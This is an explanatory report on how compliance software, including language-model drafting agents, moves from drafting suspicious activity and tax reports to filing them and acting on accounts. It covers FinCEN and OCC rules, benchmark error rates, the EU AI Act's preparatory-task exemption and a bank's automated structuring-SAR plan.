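# Automated filing and control changes in regulatory compliance tools: where drafting ends and legally consequential action begins

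## How a compliance tool's output becomes a legal act

Regulatory compliance software helps firms meet legal duties such as monitoring transactions, keeping records, and reporting taxes, emissions, side effects of medicines or suspected crime to the authorities. Much of this software only searches, sorts and fills in forms, and leaves the rest to an employee. Some products now write whole reports, and some also send them or act on customers directly by stopping a payment or locking an account. The legal weight of a draft on an analyst's screen depends on whether it is discarded or becomes a statement to the government.

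Banking shows the steps most clearly because its rules define each one. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970 requires banks to report certain transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A report remains a draft until the bank delivers it through FinCEN's official channel, at which point it counts as a filing.

### Two reports, and what "control" means

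eCFR's *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, part of the government's online edition of the federal regulations, requires a financial institution to report every cash transaction of more than $10,000, even if nobody suspects wrongdoing. This threshold report, called a currency transaction report in the United States, is due within 15 days of the transaction under eCFR's *Filing of reports*.

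In software, the reporting threshold is a setting whose correct value depends on place and date. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* describes an order, in force from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027, that requires currency exchangers, cheque cashers and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. The general threshold, by contrast, may rise. A Senate bill of October 2025, summarised in Mondaq's *The "Streamline Act" Seeks To Raise Reporting Thresholds*, would raise it to $30,000. Hill (2026), in *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*, reported that the Treasury Secretary told a House panel the administration is moving toward looser requirements.

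Filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) requires judgement. In a SAR, which many countries call a suspicious transaction report, a financial firm confidentially tells the authorities that it suspects a crime. Under eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must file one when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer means to evade the BSA's rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. On its face, "reason to suspect" means that a bank can owe a report even if none of its employees has formed a suspicion.

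Both reports bear on structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to avoid a threshold report. Structuring is itself unlawful because of its purpose, regardless of the amounts or the number of institutions or days involved. In answers issued jointly with the federal bank regulators, FinCEN (2025) told banks that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR. The bank needs some reason to think that the customer is trying to avoid the threshold report.

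In compliance work, a "control" is any arrangement by which a firm keeps itself inside the law, such as a written policy, a rule in a monitoring system or a block on an account. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the guidance federal bank examiners use, treats suspicious activity monitoring as a critical internal control. A FinCEN rule proposed in April 2026 would keep "policies, procedures, and controls" as one of the four pillars of a bank's programme, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*.

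Changing a control can therefore change what a bank detects. FFIEC gives the example of a structuring filter that responds only to daily cash above $10,000, and so misses the deposits just below that amount that structuring usually involves. Examiners expect the BSA compliance officer or senior management to approve such changes. Control execution is when a tool itself carries out a compliance measure, such as blocking a payment or altering that filter.

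### One cash deposit, from alert to correction

Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $9,400 in cash into her business account on Monday, $9,600 on Tuesday and $9,300 on Wednesday. No day's total passes $10,000, so the bank does not have to file a threshold report. If she had deposited another $2,000 in cash on Monday afternoon, the bank would have had to file one, whether or not anyone suspected her of wrongdoing. The bank's monitoring system has a rule for cash deposits just under $10,000, and on 2 March it raises an alert, a signal that a transaction or customer matches a rule or model.

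A bank has 30 calendar days to file a SAR after it first detects facts that may be grounds for one, or up to 60 if it has no suspect. This period begins once the bank has carried out an appropriate review and determined that the activity is suspicious. FFIEC tells examiners not to count from the moment software flags a transaction, since an inheritance or a house sale would also trigger a flag. The bank must still finish its review in a reasonable time.

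On 9 March an analyst finds a teller's note saying that on the Tuesday the customer brought $10,500, then put $900 back in her bag when she heard that the full sum would mean a form. The bank now has evidence that she meant to avoid the form. The analyst writes up a conclusion on 12 March, so the deadline is 11 April, or 8 April if the bank counts from the day the analyst read the note. The regulation refers to detecting facts, while the examiners' guidance refers to making a determination, so a careful bank would work to the earlier date.

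Software blurs the distinction between an alert and a review. A system that only flags deposits clearly produces just alerts. One that retrieves the teller's note, assesses it and writes that the pattern looks like structuring has done most of a review. It is unsettled whether the bank then has reason to suspect before any employee has opened the file, but a cautious bank will assume that it does.

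The next step is drafting. FinCEN lets filers save a report at any stage and return to it later, but confidentiality requirements can apply before they file it. Banks must refuse outside requests for anything that would disclose that they have prepared a SAR, and FinCEN advises them to keep customers' names out of the file names.

Examiners expect an individual or a committee to have the authority to make the final decision on whether to send the report. Here the branch manager may know the restaurant and think a report absurd, while the BSA officer, who runs the bank's compliance with the Act, disagrees. *Who Makes the Final Decision about Filing a SAR?* (Callaway, Kruhm and Castaneda, 2021) addresses this disagreement and concludes that the BSA officer decides.

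To file a report, the bank completes it on FinCEN's screen, validates it, signs it with a personal identification number (PIN), saves it and submits it. A confirmation page with a tracking number then appears, and the report's status reads "Accepted". Within 48 hours, the status changes to "Acknowledged" and the bank receives an official identifier for the report. If no confirmation page appears, the system has not accepted the report and the bank is still obliged to file it.

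Submitting a SAR also changes the legal status of documents the bank did not send. The regulation treats supporting documents as filed with the SAR, and FFIEC counts among them every record that helped the bank reach its decision. If the analyst relied on a tool-written summary, the bank must keep that summary for five years and give it to FinCEN or the police on request.

Say the report misstated Tuesday's deposit as $6,900. The bank cannot edit the filed report, because FinCEN's system does not give filers access to past reports. Instead, it completes the whole SAR again, enters the old identifier, notes the correction at the start of the narrative, and receives a new identifier. If the deposits continue, the bank may follow FinCEN's suggested timetable, with a second report at day 150 after the original detection, or file on its own schedule.

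The bank may have restricted the account while the analyst was still reading, so that large withdrawals needed a person's approval. The SAR regulation does not require this, so unless another law requires a freeze, the restriction is the bank's own measure. Investigators may even want the account to stay open. In that case, FFIEC advises the bank to ask for a written request that gives the purpose and duration, and leaves the decision to the bank. The bank must not reveal to the customer that a SAR exists, even when explaining why her transfer has not gone through.

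### Four tests for a consequential step

Any of these steps is legally consequential if it meets, starts or breaches a legal duty, asserts something to an authority, or changes someone's rights or access to money or services. How much checking a step needs beforehand depends on how fully the bank can undo it.

| Act | Legal duty | Assertion to an authority | Rights or access | Fully reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
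| Saving a draft | Meets none | No | No change | Yes |
| Closing an alert without a report | Can lead to a breach of the duty to file | No | No change | Only while time to file remains |
| Submitting a report | Meets the duty to file | Yes | No direct change | No, the bank can only file a correction |
| Holding a payment | The SAR rule does not call for it | No | Delays access to money | The money can move later, but the delay remains |
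| Closing an account | The SAR rule does not call for it | No | Ends a service | Rarely, even if the bank reopens it |

Closing an alert can have legal consequences, even though nothing leaves the bank and the customer notices nothing. If a tool had closed the restaurant alert on 3 March as normal for a cash business, without searching for tellers' notes, a supervisor could well argue that the bank had reason to suspect, because the note was in its own records. Under the eCFR, failure to meet the reporting requirements may violate the BSA. Reopening the alert in June would produce a late report.

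That argument rests on the regulation's wording, not on an enforcement case, and the examiners' guidance weakens it. FFIEC tells examiners not to criticise a bank for deciding against filing if it followed an established process, unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. This protects an honest judgement about one customer, but it gives much less protection to a bank whose badly tuned tool has closed four thousand alerts for the same wrong reason, because the process itself failed.

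Official guidance on recordkeeping is not fully consistent. FinCEN stated in October 2025 that banks need not document a decision not to file. In its examination procedures, FFIEC still directs examiners to look for ways of documenting such decisions, although it now refers them to FinCEN's October answers as the most current guidance. FinCEN (2026) then repeated the point about deposits near $10,000 in new filing instructions and added that institutions must keep appropriate records in each case, without specifying which. A bank that lets software close alerts should log the reasons anyway, because doing so takes little effort and without them nobody can later find out what the tool missed.

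Submitting a report passes the test of rights and access only because its effect on the customer is indirect. Repeated SARs on one account should lead senior staff to consider closing it, so a wrong report can start a slow process that the customer never sees. Federal law shields the bank from civil liability for reporting and for not telling the customer that it has reported.

Those words cover disclosure but do not mention holding money or closing accounts. A bank that reports the restaurant owner in error is therefore better protected legally than one that blocks her payroll in error, even though only the report went to the government. A hold can also cause harm within hours. Even if an analyst releases the transfer the next morning, the staff may already have gone unpaid.

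### Four grades of tool

Tools differ in how much of the chain they perform. A tool that drafts only produces text or filled-in fields. A tool that recommends adds a verdict, such as "file" or "close", and leaves the act to a person. A tool that acts after approval carries out the step once somebody with authority agrees. A tool that acts unless stopped carries out the step by default, and a person must intervene to prevent or reverse it. In the restaurant owner's case, a tool of this last kind could place a hold on a transfer at two in the morning, and an analyst might not see the hold until nine.

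In the commercial reporting product described in Oracle's manual *Filing Regulatory Reports*, an analyst submits a report for approval and a supervisor approves, rejects or closes it. Only approved reports can go into the electronic file sent to FinCEN, and only users with administrator-level roles can generate that file.

Each step has its own grade, so one product can have several. The same tool might draft SARs, recommend account closures and close low-scoring alerts by default. A tool that only ranks alerts by risk may be labeled as making recommendations, but if the department has time to open only the top half of the list, the tool has in effect made the decision for the bottom half. FFIEC has examiners watch for a similar problem, because a bank should not tailor the volume of its alerts and investigations solely to its existing staff.

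A related distinction appears in Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025), a law firm's reading of the annual report from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers. On that reading, a firm's supervision and record-keeping duties change materially once an AI system can take action as well as generate content, and the firm must be able to reconstruct the steps the system took. Snell & Wilmer advises firms to ask vendors whether any feature can write to internal systems, send communications or trigger further actions.

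The question matters because language-model agents have made a product's grade less fixed. In such an agent, a language model chooses its own steps and operates other software to complete them. It can draft if it has read access to the case files, and it can close alerts if it has a login that can change a case's status. FinCEN accepts reports one at a time, in batches and through direct system-to-system transfer, and a bank's supervisory user grants filing roles to other users from a menu. If the bank connects a drafting agent to an account with a filing role and supplies the PIN, the agent can file reports with no change to its model or code.

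## Drafting: how tools write reports and where drafts go wrong

The older method of drafting a report is template filling. Compliance staff write a standard paragraph with gaps, and the software fills them from the transaction database. For the restaurant owner, a template might produce a sentence stating that the customer made three cash deposits on consecutive days, each below $10,000 and together worth $28,300. Every figure comes straight from a record. But the template has no gap for a teller's note, so the best evidence in the case stays out of the report unless an analyst types it in.

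Template errors are at least consistent. Suppose a report needs the date a customer made a deposit, but an engineer links the date field to the day the bank posted it. Every report will have the same error, and correcting the template once will fix all later reports.

A language model writes new text for each case. It can draw on the teller's note to explain why the $900 matters. It can also invent a detail that fits the story but isn't in the note, such as the customer admitting to avoiding the form. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) describes how SAR software has changed. Early language tools standardised investigators' wording and cut duplication. Newer ones link flagged transactions to the relevant rules and generate a justification, which a person still reviews before submission.

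### Co-Investigator AI

In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) describe one such drafting system in detail. They first gave raw case data to general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 and asked for a SAR narrative, the free-text account of what happened. The models handled simple cases well, but in cases with several suspects and a long transaction history they invented interactions and transactions, even when told to add nothing. Correcting these drafts took up the time that drafting had saved. The paper also cites hallucination rates above 20–30% from other research, but it did not measure the rate on SARs.

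Their own system divides the work among agents, each with a narrow job:

1. An ingestion layer takes in transactions, account details, customer identifiers and risk signals, and turns them into structured summaries.
2. A privacy layer masks sensitive details before the data reaches an outside language model, and restores them for the draft.
3. A crime-type agent scans the case for red flags and ranks the likely offences, such as identity theft or the financial exploitation of an elderly person, with a confidence score for each.
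4. A planning agent uses that ranking to choose which specialist agents to run. One examines the speed and volume of payments, another examines links to high-risk countries, and others cover customer messages, locations, account health and disputes.
5. An external intelligence agent searches news reports, sanctions lists and regulators' advisories.
6. A drafting agent combines the findings into a narrative. A validation agent then compares its amounts, dates, places and identities with the structured data and the specialist agents' findings, and flags any mismatch.

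The investigator edits the draft in a secure interface, and the system feeds the edits into later drafts. The investigator is supposed to check the facts, supply whatever is missing and validate the final text. Naik and colleagues reject what they call an "approve-and-go" design. Whoever at the bank has the authority to file still decides whether to do so.

The paper's evaluation is much less thorough than its design. Before deployment, the team compared drafts with narratives written by investigators, using fixed rules and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score them. The paper reports consistently high scores but gives no figures. Six anti-money-laundering investigators from a financial technology company then rated drafts from 1 to 5. Completeness averaged 3.52 and efficiency 3.06. The paper divides these ratings by five and presents the drafts as 70% complete, with time savings of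 around 61%.

Neither percentage is a measurement. The paper reports no timings, and by the same arithmetic a tool given the lowest possible mark by every investigator would be credited with saving 20% of their time. The efficiency rating of 3.06 is almost exactly the middle of the scale. Naik and colleagues do not report the number of drafts or count the errors in them, so the exercise establishes only that six experienced people found the drafts moderately useful.

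This weakness is common in the field. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review that covers Co-Investigator AI and similar systems, finds that current offline evaluations largely leave out tests with people and tests with hostile inputs. It calls for evaluations of completeness, fidelity to the evidence, usefulness to analysts, and automation bias, the tendency of reviewers to accept a machine's output when they should have questioned it.

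### How often drafts are wrong

SARs are confidential, and nobody appears to have published an error rate for AI-drafted ones. The U.S. Treasury's *Innovative Technologies to Counter Illicit Finance Involving Digital Assets* (2026), a report to Congress, doesn't give one either. It covers AI only as one of several technologies for detecting crime that involves digital assets such as stablecoins. Treasury reviewed more than 220 public comments and did further research. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Treasury Outlines Innovation Roadmap for Countering Illicit Finance in Digital Assets* (2026), the report largely reflects those comments, including institutions' frustrations in adopting the tools. The report is therefore better evidence of what firms want from AI than of how often its drafts are wrong.

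The nearest measurement in banking is in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026), which tested the reasons a model writes for dismissing, monitoring or escalating an alert. These reasons resemble the analysis behind a SAR but are not SARs. The data was synthetic and the paper does not name its models, so the differences between its set-ups are more informative than the absolute rates.

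Tax returns allow firmer measurement because each line has a correct value. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave models every input for a set of fairly simple federal returns and asked them to calculate the main form. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) ran newer models on cases from the same benchmark, updated to tax year 2025. The paper also had models write a program to calculate returns, then tested and repaired the program on a separate set.

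*TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab research group (paper under review), withholds some facts because real clients leave things out. It provides a simulated taxpayer who answers only the specific question asked. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) covers written research answers, mostly on corporate tax, and uses a language model to grade them against checklists written by tax professionals.

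| Source | Task | Best model | Sample | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bock and colleagues | Calculate a 2024 return from complete inputs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51 returns | 32.35% of returns fully correct |
| Han and colleagues | Calculate a 2025 return, with web search | GPT-6 | 51 returns (stated) | 66% fully correct |
| Han and colleagues | Write a program that calculates 2025 returns, then repair it | GPT-6 | 51 returns (stated) | 100% fully correct |
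| Columbia DAPLab | Prepare a 2025 return and ask for missing facts | Claude Opus 5.5 | 55 returns | 64.0% with every key field correct |
| Vals AI | Answer a tax research question | Claude Fable 5.1 | 193 questions | 49.22% with every required element |
| Torres and colleagues | Explain how to handle an alert | Not named | Synthetic alerts | 3% numerical errors, 2% invented policy |

A model can get most lines right and still score low on whole returns, because an early mistake affects every line that depends on it. In the 2025 test, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 81.22% of lines right, but fewer than a third of its returns were fully correct. Bock and colleagues conclude that conventional tax engines are still necessary. They work for Column Tax, which has such an engine and benefits from that conclusion, but the later results support it.

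Without web search, GPT-6 got 38% of returns fully right, not far above the best 2025 model, although the two were tested on different tax years. Much of the recent gain seems to come from looking up the current rules. Using conventional code made a larger difference. The model that failed a third of returns when it wrote out the answers, even with web search, also wrote a program that made no mistakes on the test cases.

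The problem with the comparison is that the two methods may not have been tested on the same returns. Han and colleagues give the test set as 51 returns, but their 2025 percentages fit a set of 50 for models working alone and a set of 40 for the programs. Their separate results for programs on 2024 returns do fit 51, and GPT-6's repaired program again scored 100% on those.

A return can also have the right final amount but contain errors elsewhere. In TaxLab, Claude Fable 5.1 reached the correct final outcome on 81.8% of returns, but no model got every key field right on more than 64.0%. More than one in six of Fable 5.1's returns therefore had the right outcome but at least one wrong key field, and a reviewer who checks only the refund would approve them.

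### Four types of error

An invented fact has no source, like the transactions that appeared in Naik and colleagues' early drafts. Invented facts also appear in tax drafts. In one TaxCalcBench run, Gemini 2.5 Flash worked through a form for a health insurance credit using line descriptions that do not match the official form. Software can catch many inventions by checking whether the cited source exists. In Torres and colleagues' tests, only 62% of the citations from a model working alone pointed to evidence in the file. That share rose to 96% when the system retrieved evidence first, and to 98% with further checks.

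A draft can get a figure wrong even when the figure has a source, by misstating or miscalculating it. For a head of household with $26,000 of taxable income, Claude Opus 4 applied the tax rates and got $2,789. The official instructions require a lookup table at that income, which gives $2,792. The difference is small, but it makes the return wrong. Han and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's errors cluster in long chains of calculation, which is a good reason to use conventional code for the calculations and the model for the surrounding text.

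Code drafted by a model also needs checking. Han and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen formulas from a program written by Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference version, and seven gave a different result for at least one input. Six of the differences came from errors in the model's code, and the seventh came from an error in the reference version, which gave certain widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit when the instructions specify $200,000.

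A conclusion can be unsupported even when every fact in the draft is correct. A draft might conclude from three amounts just below $10,000 that the restaurant owner was structuring, though FinCEN has told banks that such amounts alone are not enough. Torres and colleagues tested for this problem by removing a key piece of evidence and running the model again to see whether the rationale changed, as it should if it depended on that evidence. On a scale where 1 means the rationale always changed as it should, retrieval alone scored 0.57 and the full system 0.76, so some rationales kept their conclusion after the evidence for it was removed.

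Omissions account for much of the shortfall in the Vals AI results. The typical answer earns most of the available points but lacks at least one required element. GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest answers and got only 20.7% of them fully right. Vals AI attributes this pattern more to missing elements than to false statements. Reports on cyberattacks have the same problem. *DeepFaith* (2026) cites a finding by Kramer and colleagues that fully automatic incident summaries often leave out key details and add factual errors, while summaries made with human involvement were more reliable.

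### Why omissions are the hardest to see

An analyst who doubts a transaction in a draft can look for it in the bank's records, but an omission is harder to catch because nothing in the draft points to it. To notice that a teller's note is missing, the analyst must know from another source that it exists, and the tool is often the only source the analyst reads. The tool searches the files, selects the evidence and writes the draft, and the analyst then checks the draft against the evidence the tool selected.

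Selecting evidence for a draft always leaves some out. Torres and colleagues' system gives the model a compact bundle of evidence with a fixed quota for each type, so a long case will lose some of its records. Suppose the bank keeps tellers' notes in a branch system that the drafting tool does not search. The draft describes a cash business making three ordinary deposits and states that there is no sign the customer meant to avoid a report. Its figures match the records and its citations lead to real documents, so an analyst could reasonably close the alert.

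Automated checks also miss information that never entered the system, such as a note kept elsewhere. Co-Investigator AI's validation agent looks for omissions by comparing the draft with data the system has already taken in and findings from its own agents. It can therefore catch a draft that drops a suspicious location after a specialist agent has flagged it. The 98% citation score in Torres and colleagues' tests has the same limit, since it was measured by comparing the text with the bundle and not with the bank's full records.

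Adding a second model may not help much, because different models can fail on the same point. On a public Vals AI benchmark question about tax credits in New York and California, 12 of 18 models scored zero. Eleven of them failed on the same essential point, which was how New York treats a partner who receives credits from more than one business.

Torres and colleagues partly address this problem by having the model list missing and contradictory evidence separately from supporting evidence. This works when the missing record is one that people would expect to find, such as a business account's line of business, but not when nobody would know to look for it, as with a teller's note about $900.

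TaxLab suggests a better test, because its designers know which facts they held back. A bank could run a similar test on closed cases by placing known facts in different record systems and counting how many appear in the draft. Reviewers would also benefit from a list of the systems the tool searched and those it did not.

### When drafting is more than clerical work

A drafting tool may settle a report's conclusion before an investigator sees the draft. Co-Investigator AI first ranks the likely crime types, and that ranking determines which specialist agents run. A case ranked as elder exploitation will therefore attract evidence suited to elder exploitation. The investigator can change every word of the narrative and still be working from a file that the initial ranking shaped. As Naik and colleagues note, a SAR must also carry a code that classifies the suspicious behaviour, so the top-ranked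 crime type may become part of the bank's statement to the government.

Even an unfiled draft can matter. If a tool writes that a restaurant's deposits look like structuring and an analyst closes the alert anyway, an examiner may later find the draft in the file.

A draft can also lead an analyst not to file a report. Torres and colleagues' full system escalated 75% of the truly suspicious alerts in their synthetic data. For the other 25%, it wrote a justification, with citations, for dismissing the alert or only monitoring it. An analyst with a long queue has little reason to reopen a case that comes with a tidy explanation.

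In some fields, preparing a document is itself regulated. Under the US Internal Revenue Code, anyone who prepares all or a substantial part of a tax return for pay is a tax return preparer, whether or not they sign it. A paid preparer needs an identification number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and can owe a penalty for taking an unreasonable position on the return, even though the client owes the tax. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the IRS has no general power to license preparers, but some states, including Oregon, do license them.

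The Code does not count someone as a tax return preparer merely for providing "typing, reproducing, or other mechanical assistance", or an employee for preparing the employer's own return. A company that drafts its own return with software is therefore in a different position from a business that sells finished returns to the public. The seller's status depends largely on what "mechanical" covers. Copying wages from an employer's form onto a tax return is close to typing, but deciding that a parent qualifies for a child tax credit is much harder to describe that way. Bock and colleagues also found that models reliably fail at that decision.

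### The EU exemption for preparatory tasks

European Union law also distinguishes preparation from decision, but for a narrower purpose. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists sensitive uses of AI in an annex and treats systems for those uses as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 6(3) releases a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet one of four conditions:

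- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it performs a task preparatory to an assessment in one of the listed uses.

The Act's recitals give file handling, such as indexing, searching and linking data, as an example of preparation. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market. The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as their finances, reliability or behaviour.

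All of this applies only to uses on the list. The list covers assessing individuals' creditworthiness, deciding eligibility for public benefits and selecting job applicants, but not writing suspicious transaction reports for a bank. The entry on creditworthiness also expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. An ordinary SAR drafting tool therefore does not need the exemption in Article 6(3). If a vendor advertises its tool as exempt under that article, a bank learns nothing from this about the quality of the drafts or its own duties under anti-money-laundering law.

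The exemption can determine whether a lender's tool is high-risk. A tool that sorts an applicant's payslips and bank statements into a file may well count as preparatory. If it also writes that the applicant is an unreliable payer and recommends refusal, it is profiling a person for a listed use and is high-risk, even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

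## Reports filed without a person reviewing each one

When a bank uses a drafting tool, an employee still decides whether to file each report. Threshold reports require almost no judgment because the duty to file depends on the amount of cash involved, so banks can let software file them. Suspicious activity reports are harder to automate, but one American regulator has accepted a plan to file some of them before any employee reads them.

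### Threshold reports

Software produces a currency transaction report by adding up one person's cash deposits and cash withdrawals separately for one business day, comparing each total with $10,000, and filling in the form from the bank's records. A customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $5,000 on the same day therefore stays below the threshold.

Adding up the cash is easy, but the software must also identify whose cash it is. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) summarises the regulation as imposing a duty to report cash moved "by or on behalf of any person". If a man pays $6,000 into his own account and $5,000 into his sister's on the same afternoon, a program that totals cash by account will fail to file the required report.

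Under the statute on currency reports, published on govinfo, the Treasury must exempt from reporting a bank's transactions with other banks, with government bodies, and with any business for which reports would have little or no value to law enforcement. Deciding which businesses qualify takes judgement, but that decision is made in advance and can cover a whole class of customers, so the software then only has to check a list.

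An employee who read every threshold report would mostly be checking addition. That time is better spent checking the settings and data feeds, where one mistake can suppress thousands of reports, as happened at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia.

### One bank's plan for structuring reports

The evidence in a structuring report also consists largely of amounts and dates, but structuring depends on the customer's purpose, which a list of deposits does not record. In February 2019 a bank asked the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, whether software could file these reports directly from alerts. The agency agreed, with conditions, in *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019), which was published without the bank's name.

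The potential saving was considerable. The law firm Covington's note on the letter, *OCC Issues Interpretive Guidance on Automation of Certain SAR Filings* (2019), cites a 2018 industry survey in which structuring made up about 18% of SAR activity.

The plan covered only consumer customers in the United States, and only alerts from a limited set of structuring scenarios that the bank had fixed in advance. The restaurant owner's deposits went into a business account, so an analyst would still have reviewed them. For a consumer's alert, the software would fill in the form and write the narrative from these records:

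- the customer's name, accounts, length of relationship with the bank and, where available, employment;
- a list or summary of the cash transactions, with dates and branches;
- the employee's own words, if a branch employee raised the alert;
- a data file of every reportable transaction.

The software would therefore leave out a teller's note like the one about the $900, unless the teller had raised the alert.

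The bank expected to file within 30 days of the alert in most cases, with no review to wait for.

The bank wrote exclusion rules that would take some alerts out of the automated route and send them to an analyst. An analyst would investigate if the customer had also set off an alert for something other than structuring, if the bank had filed a SAR on the customer before, or if other high-risk activity, such as wire transfers to or from certain countries, occurred close to the cash transactions. An earlier alert that the bank had closed without filing a report would not take the customer out of the automated route.

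The plan also included checks after filing. If the customer set off any kind of alert in the next 90 days, an analyst would review the original transactions along with the new ones. If police requested the underlying records, the bank would investigate manually. Staff would also read a sample of the filed reports to see whether they should have contained more information. If these checks found missing information, the bank would file an amended SAR. It would also use the sample results to improve the process.

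Read literally, the rule on earlier SARs lets software report a customer only once, because that report then counts as an earlier SAR and every later alert on the customer goes to an analyst. Every unreviewed report is therefore the bank's first on that customer.

### How the OCC reasoned

The OCC first addressed the narrative. Its regulation requires a bank to complete the SAR according to the form's instructions but does not specify a method, so a software-generated narrative is acceptable if it contains everything that FinCEN's form and guidance call for. That reasoning would allow a bank to use a language model as well as a template. However, the bank had said its automated reports would contain the same kinds of data as its existing ones, which is much easier to guarantee with fixed fields.

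Filing without an investigation was harder to justify, because the OCC reads "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" as a due diligence standard. Banks generally have to review a transaction to determine whether it is actually suspicious. But the OCC concluded that the depth of the review can vary with the kind of suspicion, and it contrasted two of the regulation's grounds for filing.

The OCC reasoned that a series of cash transactions, all below the threshold and close together, may give an objective reason to suspect that a customer is evading the BSA's rules. Software can recognise this reason because it lies in the pattern of transactions itself.

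For transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose or are out of character for the customer, the regulation adds the condition that the bank "knows of no reasonable explanation" after examining the available facts, including the background and possible purposes. A pattern alone does not meet this condition, because the bank has to look for an explanation before it can say it knows of none. For example, a retired teacher who suddenly sends $40,000 abroad might be laundering money or helping her daughter buy a flat.

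The OCC wrote in a letter that out-of-character activity might need a manual review. The letter does not directly support the argument that an AI agent able to search the bank's files can examine facts too.

The OCC added in a footnote that a bank may rebut a suspicion of structuring through a manual investigation. This matters to the customer because an analyst may find an innocent reason for the deposits and close the alert, whereas the automated process files the report before anyone has looked at the alert.

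A separate regulation requires each bank to run a compliance programme reasonably designed to meet its reporting duties. The OCC warned that a bank could file every structuring SAR it owes and still fall short of this standard if it did not regularly oversee, evaluate and update the system. A backlog of alerts, or a material failure to identify structuring, could breach both regulations.

The bank had also asked for a "regulatory sandbox", in which the OCC would take part in the project but not cite violations or impose penalties. The OCC offered early and regular feedback but refused to waive enforcement.

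Because the OCC relied on the bank's description of its own plan, the approval is limited. It left these matters open:

- **FinCEN's rules.** The bank must also comply with FinCEN's parallel SAR regulation, and had written to FinCEN separately. The OCC did not interpret that regulation.
- **The safe harbour.** The OCC took no position on whether automated reports qualify for the legal protection that banks have when they report, and left that to FinCEN.
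- **Any single report.** The software might omit information or fill in the form incompletely, and the OCC's acceptance of the process does not make such a report correct.

The OCC did not require the bank to seek approval for later changes. If the bank adds accounts or types of report, or alters the exclusion rules, it must adjust its risk controls to match, and the OCC will monitor the changes through ordinary supervision. The letter is an opinion on a plan, so it contains no count of reports filed or error rate.

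### Ten thousand alerts

Suppose a large bank's structuring scenarios raise 10,000 alerts in a year, and the bank divides them by applying the plan's limits in order.

| Reason for sending the alert to an analyst | Alerts sent to an analyst | Alerts left on the automated route |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 10,000 |
| Business account, so outside the plan | 2,800 | 7,200 |
| Another alert, not about structuring | 900 | 6,300 |
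| Earlier SAR on the customer | 1,100 | 5,200 |
| Wire transfer to or from a high-risk country near the time of the cash | 200 | 5,000 |

The software files reports on 5,000 of the 10,000 alerts, and analysts review the other 5,000. Suppose 600 of the customers the software reported trigger another alert within 90 days, the police ask for records on 40, and the bank samples 250 reports. If none of these overlap, staff review 5,890 files instead of 10,000, or about 40% fewer.

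Ten reports in the sample are missing information, and the bank amends them. If the sample is typical, about 190 more reports have similar gaps that the bank has yet to find.

Suppose that 1,500 of the automated reports are about people with a good explanation that an analyst would have found, such as a man selling his late father's tools for cash. With manual review, the bank would not have filed those reports. The plan has no reliable way to catch them. Its exclusion rules respond only to signs of greater risk, the 90-day check depends on another alert, and the sample's stated purpose is to find missing information, not unnecessary reports. Even if an analyst cleared the man's deposits last year, the software would report the same pattern this year.

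As a result, an analyst reviews a customer with transfers to a high-risk country and may clear him, while the software reports the man with the tools before anyone has considered his explanation, even though there is less evidence against him.

### The October 2025 answers

Six years after the letter, the OCC joined FinCEN in issuing the answers under which deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR. Letter 1166 had treated a run of cash transactions below $10,000 as a possible reason to suspect structuring, but a footnote to the answers states that they should not be read as conflicting with the letter or with a bank's ability to use "appropriately tailored automated monitoring systems".

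The regulators did not explain how the positions fit together. Perhaps they were distinguishing reports a bank must file from those it may file. FinCEN addressed only when a bank must file, and did not forbid filing on weaker evidence. This reading preserves the OCC's result but undercuts its reasoning, because the OCC described the plan as a way to file mandatory SARs, and many of the automated reports would be voluntary.

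Presumably, the bank's scenarios must capture more than how close a deposit is to $10,000. The OCC referred to the value and frequency of transactions "and other considerations". Bank records can sometimes show a customer's purpose. If a teller starts to enter a deposit of $10,500, cancels it and enters $9,600 a minute later, the terminal's log contains much of what a written note would have. A scenario built on cancelled entries gives the bank a reason to suspect evasion, while one that only counts deposits between $9,000 and $10,000 does not. The OCC did not publish the 2019 scenarios, so outsiders cannot tell which kind the bank used.

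Under the joint answers, banks also do not have to conduct a separate review of a customer after filing a SAR. The bank's 90-day check is narrower than such a review because it begins only when a new alert arrives. But a bank that dropped the check would no longer be following the process the OCC accepted.

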